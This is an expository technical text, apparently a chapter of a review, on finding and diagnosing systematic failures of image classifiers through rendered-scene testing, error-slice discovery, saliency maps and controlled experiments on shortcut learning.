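SpatialTunnel tested a cue that its makers already suspected. To find failures that nobody suspects yet, researchers either build scenes and vary them systematically or search existing labelled images for groups on which a classifier does badly. Built scenes can show configurations that are rarely photographed, such as a bus on its side, while existing images show real objects in real surroundings.

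### From a 3D scene to a failure report

*3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) introduced a general tool for testing classifiers on rendered scenes. The user supplies 3D models of objects and their surroundings, then chooses which properties to vary, such as orientation, distance, background and texture, and over what range. A search policy, such as a grid, picks the combinations to test. The program renders each scene, runs the classifier on the image and stores the prediction with all the settings. A dashboard then plots accuracy against any two settings as a heat map, while the user fixes the others or averages over them.

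The main experiments used rendered objects from 16 ImageNet classes to test a ResNet-18 that correctly classifies 69.8% of the photographs in ImageNet's validation set. The researchers first rendered each object in an easy pose on a white background. Accuracy on these images was 100% for the baseball and the lemon, but 17.5% for the bowl and 13.4% for the mug. On ImageNet photographs, it was 84% for bowls and 42% for mugs. If a classifier can't recognise a rendered object even in an easy pose, its errors in harder poses are weak evidence of a geometric failure.

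They then rendered the objects at random positions, orientations and sizes in 20 surroundings. Orientation made little difference to accuracy for symmetric objects such as the tennis ball but a large difference for the drill, much as Alcorn and colleagues had found for soccer balls and buses in their pose search. The renderer also records which part of the object each pixel shows, so the researchers could colour each part by the classifier's accuracy when that part was visible.

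The classifier was less accurate on the mug when its inside was visible. Mugs in ImageNet usually contain coffee, so Leclerc and colleagues tested whether the contents mattered by filling the rendered mug with various mixtures of water, milk and coffee. The predicted class was the same for all mixtures at only 20.7% of the viewpoints, so part of the apparent viewpoint failure was due to the mug's contents. One researcher went from the hypothesis to this result in less than a day.

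Some failures appear only when two properties change together. The classifier was generally very accurate on an orange at twice the normal zoom, but it failed at that zoom in one brightly lit mountain scene. Testing zoom levels against a single background could easily have missed this failure.

Errors on rendered images matter only if they also occur on photographs. To check whether they do, Leclerc and colleagues built a 3D copy of a real studio and chose ten rendered scenes per object, five that the classifier got right and five that it got wrong. They recreated each scene in the studio, using a phone app that overlaid the rendering on the camera's view. The classifier was right on both the rendering and the photograph, or wrong on both, 85% of the time. Chance agreement would have been 50%, because half of the chosen renderings were errors. Agreement was higher for objects made of simple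 materials, such as the bowl and the sandal, than for metal ones such as the hammer. The check covered one room and one classifier, so it is less informative about other settings, such as street scenes.

### How many scenes a test needs

The number of possible scenes grows quickly with the number of factors. Suppose a test uses ten values for each of the six numbers that describe a pose. Varying one number at a time takes 60 images. Covering every combination of values for each pair of numbers takes 1,500, which would be enough to find a failure like the orange's. Covering every combination of all six numbers takes a million.

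In the most demanding 3DB experiments, each image took about 15 seconds to render, so a million images would take about 174 days if rendered one after another. Leclerc and colleagues used many processors at once to render about 100 images per second, which would reduce the time to under three hours. At that rate, rendering a million images for each combination of 16 objects and 20 surroundings would take about 37 days.

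A random sample is enough to estimate average accuracy, no matter how many factors vary. If the true accuracy is 70%, a sample of 1,000 scenes will usually give an estimate within three percentage points of it. Random samples are much worse at finding rare failures. If only one scene in 10,000 causes a particular error, a sample of 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of including such a scene. A search that uses the classifier's answer on each scene to choose the next one can find such errors with fewer images.

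### Searching inside the training distribution

In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) used such a search to find errors that neither an unusual viewpoint nor a spurious correlation could explain. They rendered about half a million images of objects from 11 categories, all with the same plain material and background. They described the camera with ten numbers: three each for its position, the point it was aimed at and its upward direction, and one for its field of view. They drew these numbers from the same ranges for every category, in both training and testing, so the camera settings gave no information about the label.

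Their method, CMA-Search, starts from a correctly classified image and proceeds in rounds:

1. It draws a batch of slightly different camera settings from a bell curve centred on the current ones.
2. It renders an image for each setting and runs the classifier on it.
3. If the classifier makes an error, the search stops.
4. Otherwise, it keeps the settings that gave the correct class the lowest probability, moves the centre of the bell curve towards them and reshapes the curve to favour the directions in which they lie.

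The search ends after 15 rounds if it has found nothing. It stays within the training ranges and needs only the classifier's outputs, whereas the better of Alcorn and colleagues' pose searches estimated gradients. Madan and colleagues had also tried using gradients, but gradients worked poorly with so few scene parameters.

The table compares each network's accuracy on random test images with the share of correctly classified images for which the search found an error nearby. DeiT is a vision transformer designed to need less training data. The last column gives the average change in the camera settings, as a percentage of their range.

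| Network | Accuracy on random images | Error found nearby | Change in camera settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-aliased convolutional network | 82% | 45% | 2.3% |
| Shift-invariant convolutional network | 80% | 53% | 2.2% |
| ResNet-18, pretrained | 76% | 58% | 1.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 75% | 71% | 1.8% |
| DeiT, distilled version | 64% | 86% | 1.2% |
| DeiT | 63% | 85% | 1.3% |
| Vision transformer | 58% | 85% | 1.3% |

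The search succeeded more often on the less accurate networks. ResNet-18 is wrong on a quarter of random images, so it is not very surprising that many of its correct answers have an error close by. The search stops at the first error, so it does not measure the error rate in the area around an image. Some of the views were probably hard for people too, since the camera could be anywhere around an untextured object.

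The errors showed no clear pattern across camera positions, viewing directions or fields of view, so no simple description such as "seen from below" would have covered them, unlike errors caused by a location shortcut.

Madan and colleagues attribute the errors to a shortage of training examples near the boundaries between classes. In a simpler test with two classes of random points, networks with over 99% accuracy still made errors within the training ranges. Removing these errors took almost a hundred times as many examples in 100 dimensions as in 20, and in 500 dimensions, 10 million examples were not enough. The rendered images were also sparse. Just two values for each of the ten camera parameters would give 1,024 combinations, and each object had only 1,000 training images. A training set can therefore cover the full range of every factor and still contain few examples of any particular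 combination.

Madan and colleagues also applied CMA-Search to ImageNet photographs, for which no 3D scene exists. They used an image generator that takes one photograph and produces the view from a slightly different camera position. The search found small changes in viewpoint that caused errors in both ResNet-18 and CLIP. The generator could move the camera but not turn it or change the lighting. The researchers excluded blurry images it produced. They present the results as examples and do not estimate how common such errors are.

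A classifier can also fail on a generated image because of a flaw unrelated to the viewpoint. A simple control would be to run the photograph through the generator without moving the camera. If the classifier then fails, the generator caused the error.

### Searching labelled images for error slices

Searching existing images starts from the classifier's answers on a labelled collection. An error slice is a group $S$ of images that share a describable property and satisfy

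$$\text{error rate}(S) - \text{error rate}(\text{all other images}) > \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the smallest difference that matters for the application. Suppose that a test set has 200 photographs of small objects, of which the classifier gets 50 wrong, and 1,800 other photographs, of which it gets 144 wrong. The error rates are 25% and 8%, a difference of 17 percentage points. The overall error rate is 9.7%, which gives no hint of the problem. The shared property is an essential part of the definition. Without it, anyone could collect all the misclassified images and call them a slice with a 100% error rate.

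If a dataset records each object's size, sorting the images by size is enough to find this slice. Most datasets don't, so slice-discovery methods look for groups in the images' embeddings. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) does this in three steps.

The first step uses CLIP to turn every image into an embedding, so that images with similar content lie close together. The second step divides the images into slices by content and error together. It assumes that each slice $S_j$ has a typical range of embeddings $z$, a typical mix of correct labels $y$ and a typical mix of predictions $\hat{y}$. Fitting the slices means choosing these properties to make the following quantity as large as possible across the images:

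$$\sum_j P(S_j)\, P(z \mid S_j)\, \big[P(y \mid S_j)\, P(\hat{y} \mid S_j)\big]^{\gamma}$$

The number $\gamma$ sets how much the errors count relative to the content. Suppose two slices are the same size, and 90% of the images in each show birds. The classifier answers "bird" on 90% of the first slice and 10% of the second. It misses the bird in a new image whose content fits the first slice 20 times better. The label and prediction contribute 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the first slice and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the second, so they favour the second by nine to one. With $\gamma$ = 1, content outweighs error, and the image belongs to the first slice with a probability of 69%. With $\gamma$ = 2, the errors favour the second slice by 81 to one, and the image belongs to that slice with a probability of 80%. A very high $\gamma$ would group images that share only the type of error.

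The third step describes each slice in words. Domino averages the embeddings in the slice and subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class. If that class is birds, for example, this removes what birds have in common and leaves what distinguishes the images in the slice. Domino then compares the result with the text embeddings of thousands of phrases and picks the best match. On natural images, the top phrase was the correct name of the slice or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of slice. A later section covers whether such descriptions help people.

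Domino's descriptions are probably less reliable for geometry. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou found that CLIP-like models embed sentences about left and right almost identically, so subtracting a class average is unlikely to make "a bird on the left" the best match. The grouping step has a similar weakness if the image embeddings contain little information about position.

### Grouping by loss or by concepts

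Domino's mixture model was inspired by Spotlight, which Greg d'Eon and colleagues introduced in 2021. Spotlight looks for dense regions of the classifier's own embedding space where the loss is high. It does not separately consider the correct label or the classifier's prediction. It also gives no descriptions, so a person has to look through the images and work out what they share. An advantage is that the classifier's embedding may contain a cue that CLIP's leaves out.

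Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) object in *CB-SLICE* that an explanation from a separate model such as CLIP may not match the actual cause of the classifier's error. Their method works on concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts, such as "webbed feet", and then predict the label from those concepts alone. When the concept predictions cause a wrong label, the method can trace the error to them.

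CB-SLICE first finds the concepts that most affect the classifier's wrong answers. For a concept that the model considers present with probability $\hat{c}$, it computes

$$T = (1-\hat{c})\, D(\hat{y}_{0} \,\|\, \hat{y}) + \hat{c}\, D(\hat{y}_{1} \,\|\, \hat{y})$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the original class probabilities, while $\hat{y}_0$ and $\hat{y}_1$ are the probabilities after setting the concept to absent or present. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Suppose a model gives two classes 50% each and considers a concept 20% likely to be present. Setting it to absent changes the probabilities to 60% and 40%, for a divergence of 0.02. Setting it to present changes them to 10% and 90%, for a divergence of 0.37. The score is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.37, or about 0.09. A concept that the label does not depend on would score zero.

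The method then groups the misclassified images by their values for the highest-scoring concepts, favouring groups whose images share both the true concepts and the predicted ones. To explain a group, it changes one concept at a time and records which changes would most alter an image's membership. Finally, it ranks the groups, favouring large ones whose images are similar and received the same wrong label.

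Konforti and colleagues' CB-SLICE recovered known biases better than earlier methods on several benchmarks. However, it works on an ordinary ResNet only after the network has been rebuilt around concepts, and it can name a geometric cause only if the list of concepts includes one, such as "object near the edge". It also groups only misclassified images, so every group has an error rate of 100%. Finding out whether small dogs are a problem, for example, also requires counting the small dogs that the model classified correctly.

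### Failures tied to one object's place

Scoring whole images can hide a failure that affects only one object. This is easiest to see in object detection, where a model has to find every object in a picture. Suppose that a detector misses half of all partly hidden faces but only 5% of other faces, a tenfold difference. If any missed face makes the whole image count as an error, the error rate is 40% for photographs of ten unobstructed faces and 68% for photographs in which one of the ten is partly hidden. The difference is now less than twofold because the detector can also miss any of the other nine faces.

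A related problem is that embeddings of whole images can be far apart even when the images share a small object in the same place. If two photographs have only a small dog in the top right corner in common, and one shows a beach and the other a kitchen, a clustering method may put them in different groups. This problem also affects classifiers that give each image a single label.

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) scores regions of an image separately. It starts with written hypotheses about when a model might fail. A language model generates some of these by listing likely difficulties from a short description of the task. Others come from a vision-language model's captions of individual regions, which can reveal peculiarities of the dataset.

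For each hypothesis, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person", a vision-language model receives the image with one region marked and has to answer "yes" or "no". The method turns its raw scores for the two words into a number between 0 and 1:

$$c = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

Scores of 2 for "yes" and 0 for "no" give a value of 0.88. The method keeps regions with a value above 0.5 and checks whether the tested model makes more errors as the value rises. In one example, it rejected the hypothesis that the detectors fail on very distant cars, because the errors did not follow a consistent trend.

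Scoring regions instead of whole images improved the results for faces partly hidden by objects. Of the ten regions that best matched the hypothesis, an average of eight belonged to the correct slice, compared with six when the researchers used whole images. This measure is called precision at 10. The comparison covers a single hypothesis, but the rest of the method stayed the same, so scoring regions probably caused the gain.

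Zhang and colleagues also built a benchmark from more than 12,000 photographs, with 21 slices for detection and 21 for segmentation (marking the exact outline of each object). Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to the slices. Some slices are geometric, such as faces that are not upright. For detection, GH-ESD's precision at 10 was 0.73, compared with 0.63 for the best earlier method, which uses short tags instead of full hypotheses. An older method, which the researchers adapted by giving each image a single error label, scored 0.28.

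These scores may be higher than a user would see in practice because the researchers replaced every prediction outside the listed slices with the correct answer, which removed unrelated errors that could produce misleading groups. The method also depends on a vision-language model to recognise the configuration in each region, and such models can be unreliable on spatial questions, as described in the previous section.

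### Tests with planted failures

No one has a full list of a real classifier's failures, so researchers test a failure-finding method by planting known failures and counting how many it recovers. Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 such tests from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, planting slices, or subsets of the data, on which a classifier does poorly. Some slices were rare in training (a coverage gap), in some the label correlated with another property, and in others many training labels were wrong. Their method, Domino, recovered the planted slices in 36% of the tests, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

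The results for correlated properties are the most relevant to shortcuts. On these slices, Domino's grouping step did worse than a baseline that simply grouped images by their correct and predicted labels. CLIP's embeddings had a much smaller advantage over the classifier's own than on the other kinds of slice. Eyuboglu and colleagues suggest that a classifier that relies on a property probably represents it. If so, the classifier's own embeddings are better than CLIP's for finding a location shortcut.

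Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, tested position directly. In their benchmark, SpotCheck, the classifier has to detect whether a square is present in simple drawings of squares, rectangles, circles and text. To cause a failure, they chose a combination of five to seven properties, such as a striped orange square together with text on a noisy background, and gave every training image with that combination the wrong label. The classifiers were nearly always wrong on these images and about 99% accurate on the rest.

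A method can split one planted slice into several groups, so SpotCheck counts those groups together. A group counts towards a planted slice if at least 80% of its images belong to that slice. The method recovers the slice if such groups together contain at least 80% of the slice's images. For example, suppose a planted slice has 100 images and a method returns one group of 45 images, 40 from the slice, and another of 50 images, 46 from the slice. Both groups count towards the slice. If they do not overlap, they contain 86 of its 100 images, so the method has recovered it. The false discovery rate is the share of returned groups that count towards no planted slice.

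The researchers compared four methods, including Barlow and their own method, PlaneSpot. Barlow fits a decision tree to the embeddings of a separate, specially trained network. PlaneSpot compresses the classifier's embeddings to two dimensions and groups images by their position in that space and by the classifier's confidence. A second experiment used photographs from the COCO collection, with a lower threshold of 50%.

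| Method | Slices recovered, drawings | False discoveries, drawings | Slices recovered, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

Even the best method missed half of the planted slices in photographs, despite the easier threshold. The methods also did worse when a classifier had several planted failures, often because they merged two of them into one group. The false discovery rate cannot be measured for photographs, because a group that matches no planted slice may still be a real failure.

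All four methods were less likely to recover a slice when its definition included whether the square was above or below the centre line. This is the most direct evidence that slice-discovery methods are worse at finding failures that depend on position. PlaneSpot and Spotlight, which are based on the classifier's embeddings, were less sensitive than the other two methods to the type of property that defined a slice.

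However, wrong labels are an unusual cause of geometric failure. Plumb and colleagues also tried creating a coverage gap by leaving all images of a combination out of training. This did not produce the intended failure in any of the 50 cases, because the classifiers generalized to the missing combinations of simple properties. Recovery rates for mislabelled drawings may therefore be a poor guide to how well the same methods would find failures on unfamiliar viewpoints in photographs.

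A medical example comes closer to a real viewpoint failure. In *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) trained classifiers to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. Only 2% of the training images with an enlarged heart showed the chest from the side. They then used an extended version of Domino to find slices. On average, the ten highest-ranked images in the best slice included 6.2 from this underrepresented group with image embeddings alone, and 9.1 with embeddings of the written image records alone. The group made up 30% of all misclassified images.

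The records did so well because they list the view directly. They list medical devices less directly, and for the planted failure involving those devices, the records scored slightly below the images. When a collection has records of viewpoint, position or size, checking accuracy against them is therefore a sensible first step. If annotators have drawn a box around an object, the box gives its position and size without further labelling.

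### False alarms

A method that examines many groups will find some with high error rates by chance. Suppose that a classifier has a true error rate of 5% on every kind of image, so that no error slice exists, and that someone examines 1,000 candidate slices of 20 images each. The average slice has one error. The probability that a slice has at least four is

$$P(X \ge 4) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{3} \binom{20}{k}\, 0.05^k\, 0.95^{20-k} \approx 0.016$$

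so about 16 of the 1,000 slices will have an error rate of 20% or more. That is about 15 percentage points above the rest, which would pass the 10-point threshold that Eyuboglu and colleagues used. Each of the 16 may also have a convincing description, because images with similar embeddings usually do have something in common.

This calculation assumes that the candidates were formed without using the errors. Most slice-discovery methods do use them, which makes the problem worse. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a classifier that is right on 90% of photographs of zebras with people. A method that returns only the misclassified 10% would make the classifier's accuracy on such photographs look like zero.

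The remedy is to use one set of images to find the slices and another to measure their error rates. If the 16 false alarms each get 20 new images, each again has a 1.6% chance of four or more errors, so on average only 0.25 of them will pass a second time. A real slice with an error rate of 30% would pass 89% of the time. One with an error rate of 20% would pass only 59% of the time, so 20 images are too few to confirm it reliably. With 100 new images and a threshold of 12 errors, the slice with a 20% error rate would pass about 99% of the time, and a false alarm about 0.4% of the time.

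The new images must match the slice's description whether or not the classifier gets them right. If the rule for choosing them uses the classifier's answers, it will select errors again. The new images also lose their value as a test if someone keeps adjusting the slices until they pass.

When there are too few images to split, a statistical correction can help. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure makes the test stricter as the number of candidates grows, to limit the expected share of false alarms among the slices it accepts. With a limit of 5% and 1,000 candidates, a slice of 20 images would need seven errors to pass if no other slice stood out. Zhang and colleagues report that a version of their trend test gave stable results under this correction. Their original test is more exposed to chance because it takes the steepest slope from many overlapping sets of regions, some with as few as five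 members.

Suspected failures are easier to check with rendered scenes than with photographs, because the program can produce another hundred images of the same configuration. With photographs, someone has to find or take new ones, and the configurations most likely to be missing from the training data are also the hardest to find in existing collections.

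## How the cause of a failure is identified

A confirmed error slice, such as small dogs that a classifier labels "bird", shows where the errors are but not whether a shortcut, a coverage gap or an ambiguous view caused them. To find the cause, developers often start with a saliency map, which highlights the image regions that most affected the output.

### How a saliency map is computed

The simplest saliency map uses gradients. A program works out how much a class score would change with a small change in each pixel, and the map displays the size of that change. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used a method that divides the score itself among the pixels. It starts at the output and passes the score back one layer at a time. If unit $j$ has relevance $R_j$, and input $i$ contributed $z_{ij}$ to that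 unit's value, the input receives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j$$

For example, if a unit has a relevance of 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, it passes back 6 to the first and 2 to the second. A third method, Grad-CAM, weights each feature map of a late convolutional layer by its average gradient and adds up the weighted maps, which gives a coarser picture.

The example of the stars and moons shows why such maps can mislead. The linear unit described earlier separates them by location alone, with a weight of +1 for every pixel in the top right and bottom left quarters and −1 for the rest. When a white star lies in the top right, each of its pixels contributes 1 to the score and each black pixel contributes 0. The relevance map therefore highlights exactly the star, which could suggest that the unit detects its shape. A rule that counts white pixels would produce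 the same map. A gradient map that shows only sizes doesn't help either, because the gradient of a linear unit is its weights, and these all have size 1, so the map is uniform for every image. Including the signs would reveal the four quarters.

It is hard to tell from a saliency map whether a classifier used a property that cannot be separated from the object's own pixels. For example, the map may show that the classifier used a cup and a plate, but not whether it mattered that the cup was on the left.

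In *Right for the Right Concept*, Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020) trained a small convolutional network on images of handwritten digits in which each digit class had its own colour. The network scored 100% on the training images but 23% on test images without this pairing. When it classified a zero as a nine because the zero had the colour of the nines, Grad-CAM highlighted the zero. The map correctly located the evidence but did not show that the network was relying on colour.

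### CLEVR-Hans

Stammer and colleagues built CLEVR-Hans, a set of rendered scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders. It is named after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. In the three-class version, class 1 scenes contain a large cube and a large cylinder, and the large cube is always grey in training. Class 2 scenes contain a small sphere and a small metal cube, and the sphere is always metal in training. Class 3 scenes contain a large blue sphere and a small yellow one, with no misleading cue. The test scenes vary the colour of the large cube in class 1 and the material of the sphere in class 2.

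The researchers compared a convolutional network with a model that first turns the scene into a table and then predicts the class from that table. The table has one row per object, listing its shape, size, colour, material and coordinates. They also trained a corrected version of each model by adding a penalty when its explanation differed from the right one. The right explanation was a map of the relevant objects for the convolutional network and the true class rule for the table-based model.

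| Model | Accuracy, cue as in training | Accuracy, cue varied |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 99.6% | 70.3% |
| Convolutional network, corrected maps | 99.7% | 70.8% |
| Table-based model | 98.6% | 81.7% |
| Table-based model, corrected explanations | 100.0% | 91.3% |

After the correction, the convolutional network's maps clearly highlighted the relevant objects, but its accuracy hardly changed. A map can therefore look right while the classifier still depends on the wrong property. On a seven-class version, the same correction raised accuracy from 84.5% to 89.3%, so focusing the network on the relevant objects helps in some cases.

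To explain the table-based model, Stammer and colleagues used integrated gradients. This method moves gradually from a baseline table $\tilde z$, here all zeros, to the actual table $z$ and adds up the gradients on the way. The importance of entry $j$ for the prediction $g$ is

$$IG_j = (z_j - \tilde z_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial g\big(\tilde z + \alpha(z-\tilde z)\big)}{\partial z_j}\,d\alpha$$

Suppose a model multiplies an object's entries for "grey" and "cube", so that only a grey cube gets a score of 1. Each entry then receives an importance of 0.5. The explanation lists "grey" alongside "cube", which a map of the cube's pixels could not do.

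After identifying the colour grey, the researchers tested whether it caused the errors on class 1 by retraining the model with a single rule, that grey must never affect the answer. Accuracy on class 1 rose from 53.0% to 83.5%, so grey was a major cause of those errors. Accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%, which implies that the rule lowered accuracy on the other two classes from about 96% to 83%.

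Experiments on CLEVR-Hans have not settled whether such explanations can expose a geometric shortcut. The misleading cues are always colour, material, shape or size, although some class rules in the seven-class version involve position, such as three spheres in the left half of the scene or a cyan object in front of two red ones. An object's size and coordinates have their own entries in the table, but a relation such as "in front of" depends on comparing two entries. If a model subtracts one object's depth of 0.3 from another's depth of 0.7, integrated gradients gives them importances of −0.3 and 0.7. Stammer and colleagues keep only the positive values, so the explanation would leave out one of the two objects. Photographs also come without a reliable table of this kind, whereas the researchers trained the first part of their model on labelled scenes of the same simple solids.

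### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations help people who, unlike Stammer and colleagues, do not know what to look for. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, after adding a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the images of one class. To check that a network relied on the cue, they added it to images that the network had placed in other classes. They counted the network as relying on the cue if more than 85% of these images moved to the class with the cue. In the networks used for comparison, fewer than 10% moved.

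One study measured the visual similarity of saliency maps on a scale where identical maps score 1 and unrelated maps score close to 0. Gradient maps from networks that relied on the tag in hand X-rays scored 0.65 against an ideal map that highlights only the tag, but maps from networks that ignored the tag scored 0.56. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a network uses it.

Someone who doesn't suspect a tag may look only at images without one. On these images, the gradient maps of the biased and unbiased networks had a similarity of 0.37. Adebayo and colleagues treat scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, so the maps did differ. But a developer usually has no unbiased network to compare with, and an untagged image contains nothing to suggest that tags matter. The blur was hard to detect even when the researchers were looking for it.

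TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on concepts that the user supplies. In tests, it detected the tag and the stripes when those were among the concepts. When the list contained only medical concepts, the results for biased and unbiased networks did not differ significantly.

In one study, 200 participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Those who were not warned about shortcuts gave biased classifiers a median rating of 3 when they saw any of three types of explanation, and 4 when they saw none. The explanations may have made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifiers. Among participants who were warned, only those shown TCAV explanations gave a median rating below 3. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more favourable to some explanation methods and argues that they may be effective for unknown shortcuts.

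### Clustering the maps

Sorting thousands of relevance maps into groups may reveal a pattern that is easy to miss in a single map. Lapuschkin and colleagues' method, SpRAy, computes a relevance map for every image of a class, shrinks the maps to the same size and links each map to the ones most like it. It then searches the resulting network for clusters, and a person inspects the few that stand out.

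One study mapped which parts of each image influenced a classifier's decision, then grouped similar maps. The classifier, an older type based on Fisher vectors, had learned to recognise horses from a public collection of photographs. The maps fell into four clusters. In one, the classifier relied on horses and riders, and in another on hurdles and similar surroundings. In the other two it relied on a photographer's source tag, with one cluster for upright pictures and one for wide pictures. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, usually at the bottom left, and nobody had noticed it in years of use. The benchmark score did not reveal the problem, because the classifier's average precision for horses was 80.5%, close to the 81.6% of a neural network that relied on the horses themselves.

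The clusters only suggested a cause, so the researchers edited the pictures to test it. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, it classified the car as a horse.

The same classifier had learned geometric cues. It recognised boats by water at the bottom of the picture and used sky in the top two quarters as evidence for "aeroplane". Boats below the horizon counted against "boat" because they hid some of the water. The classifier represents eight areas of each image separately, including the four quarters, so it can easily learn where a cue usually appears. In the neural network, SpRAy showed that the "aeroplane" class depended partly on padding, the repeated border pixels that made each picture square. The padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. The researchers had missed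 this dependence when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by eye.

Clustering works best when a cue occupies its own pixels and appears in roughly the same place in each image. It would not distinguish a classifier that recognises centred dogs by their shape from one that recognises them by their position, since both would produce maps that highlight a dog in the centre.

### Mapping several shortcuts in one model

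With SpRAy, a person has to decide which clusters are shortcuts. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* does part of this automatically by comparing the network under examination with two others. A reference network learns the same labels from balanced data, and an attribute network learns to predict the suspected cue, such as the background.

For each image, the method divides the three saliency maps into a grid and ranks the squares by importance. It then removes from the examined network's ranking $u$ and the attribute network's ranking $v$ whatever the reference network's ranking $w$ can predict with a straight-line fit. The correlation between the two remainders is the shortcut score:

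$$\rho_{\text{shortcut}} = \operatorname{corr}\big(r_{u|w},\, r_{v|w}\big)$$

A high score means the examined network and the attribute network share a pattern that the reference network lacks. The squares' individual contributions to the correlation form a shortcut map, and swapping the roles of the reference and attribute networks gives a map of evidence for the real task. The method then sorts the combined maps into recurring patterns (eight in the main analysis), and one image can belong to several. Sorting separates shortcuts that occur in different groups of images, which an average over the whole collection would blur together. On chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the attribute, shortcut maps concentrated on the breast shadow and other areas outside the lungs, while task maps highlighted the lungs.

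The researchers tested the maps by hiding an eighth of each image. On photographs of birds against land or water, hiding the squares with the most task evidence according to the maps lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy by 26.5 percentage points, while hiding random squares lowered it by 8.7 points. This showed that the maps were good at locating evidence for the task. Hiding the shortcut squares raised accuracy by 1.3 points but widened the gap between the best and worst groups of images by 1.7 points, so it did not reliably remove the bias.

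The method requires a named attribute and handles only one at a time, and the researchers warn that its maps do not show causes. It would probably also work poorly on a pure location shortcut. On the stars and moons, all three networks might highlight the same shape, and subtracting the reference network's pattern would remove most of what the other two share.

### Crossing the label with the suspected factor

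An experiment can avoid this problem by directly changing the suspected factor. Suppose a classifier chooses among ten kinds of animal and often calls small dogs "bird". A tester prepares pictures of dogs and birds, showing each animal at a large and a small size while keeping its position and background the same. The accuracies below are invented to illustrate what each cause would produce.

| Result | Shortcut from small size to "bird" | Coverage gap for small animals | Ambiguous small views |
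|---|---|---|---|
| Large dogs | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Small dogs | 25% | 55% | 45% |
| Large birds | 60% | 95% | 95% |
| Small birds | 97% | 57% | 46% |
| Share of errors on small dogs that are "bird" | 90% | 12% | 13% |
| People's accuracy on small dogs | 96% | 96% | 48% |

With a shortcut, shrinking the animal hurts dogs and helps birds. With a coverage gap or an ambiguous view, it hurts both. A single number captures the difference:

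$$\text{interaction} = \big[A(\text{bird, small}) - A(\text{bird, large})\big] - \big[A(\text{dog, small}) - A(\text{dog, large})\big]$$

Here $A$ is accuracy. The interaction is 107 points for the shortcut, 2 for the coverage gap and 1 for the ambiguous views. Accuracy on small dogs alone could not distinguish these causes, because a severe coverage gap might also lower it to 25%.

The wrong labels provide a second check. If errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, "bird" would receive about 11% of them. Real errors are less even, because a small dog may look like a small cat, and Alcorn and colleagues found that unusual poses also produced recurring wrong labels. Testing other animals therefore helps. If small cats and small horses are also labelled "bird", a link between size and "bird" is much more likely than a chance resemblance. A classifier with only the classes "dog"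 and "bird" cannot provide this evidence, because it labels every misclassified dog "bird".

Neither check distinguishes a coverage gap from an ambiguous view, so the tester also has to show the pictures to people and have them choose from the same ten names. They need enough time to look, since people in Ollikka and colleagues' study did much worse after a brief glimpse. If people still fail under these conditions, the views are probably ambiguous.

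Shrinking a dog in an image also removes detail and exposes more background. To control for lost detail, the tester can blur the large dogs until they show no more detail than the small ones. If the classifier still recognises the blurred large dogs, lost detail does not explain its errors on the small ones.

Researchers can also change a factor inside the network. In *Interchange Interventions on Vision Models*, Bunnapradist trained a ResNet on pictures of coloured shapes and replaced the internal values that seemed to encode one factor with the corresponding values from another picture. The answer changed as intended in 95% of cases for background colour, 76% for the shapes' colour and 68% for the type of shape. Bunnapradist left position for future work. The procedure is trained to select internal values whose replacement produces the intended answer, so a high score is less direct evidence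 than the result of editing a picture.

### Changing only the correlation in training

A crossed test shows how a trained classifier behaves, but finding out what in the training data caused that behavior requires retraining it on different data. Balancing the groups is the obvious change, but it usually changes two things at once. The hypothetical training sets below, each with 10,000 images of dogs and birds, illustrate this.

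| Training set | Large dogs | Small dogs | Large birds | Small birds | Link between size and label | Evenness of sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated | 4,500 | 500 | 500 | 4,500 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Balanced | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Uncorrelated, small animals rare | 4,500 | 500 | 4,500 | 500 | 0 | 0.47 |

The last two columns use measures from *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The link is the normalised mutual information between size and label, which is 0 when size gives no information about the label and 1 when it determines the label. Evenness is the normalised entropy of size, which is 1 when both sizes are equally common.

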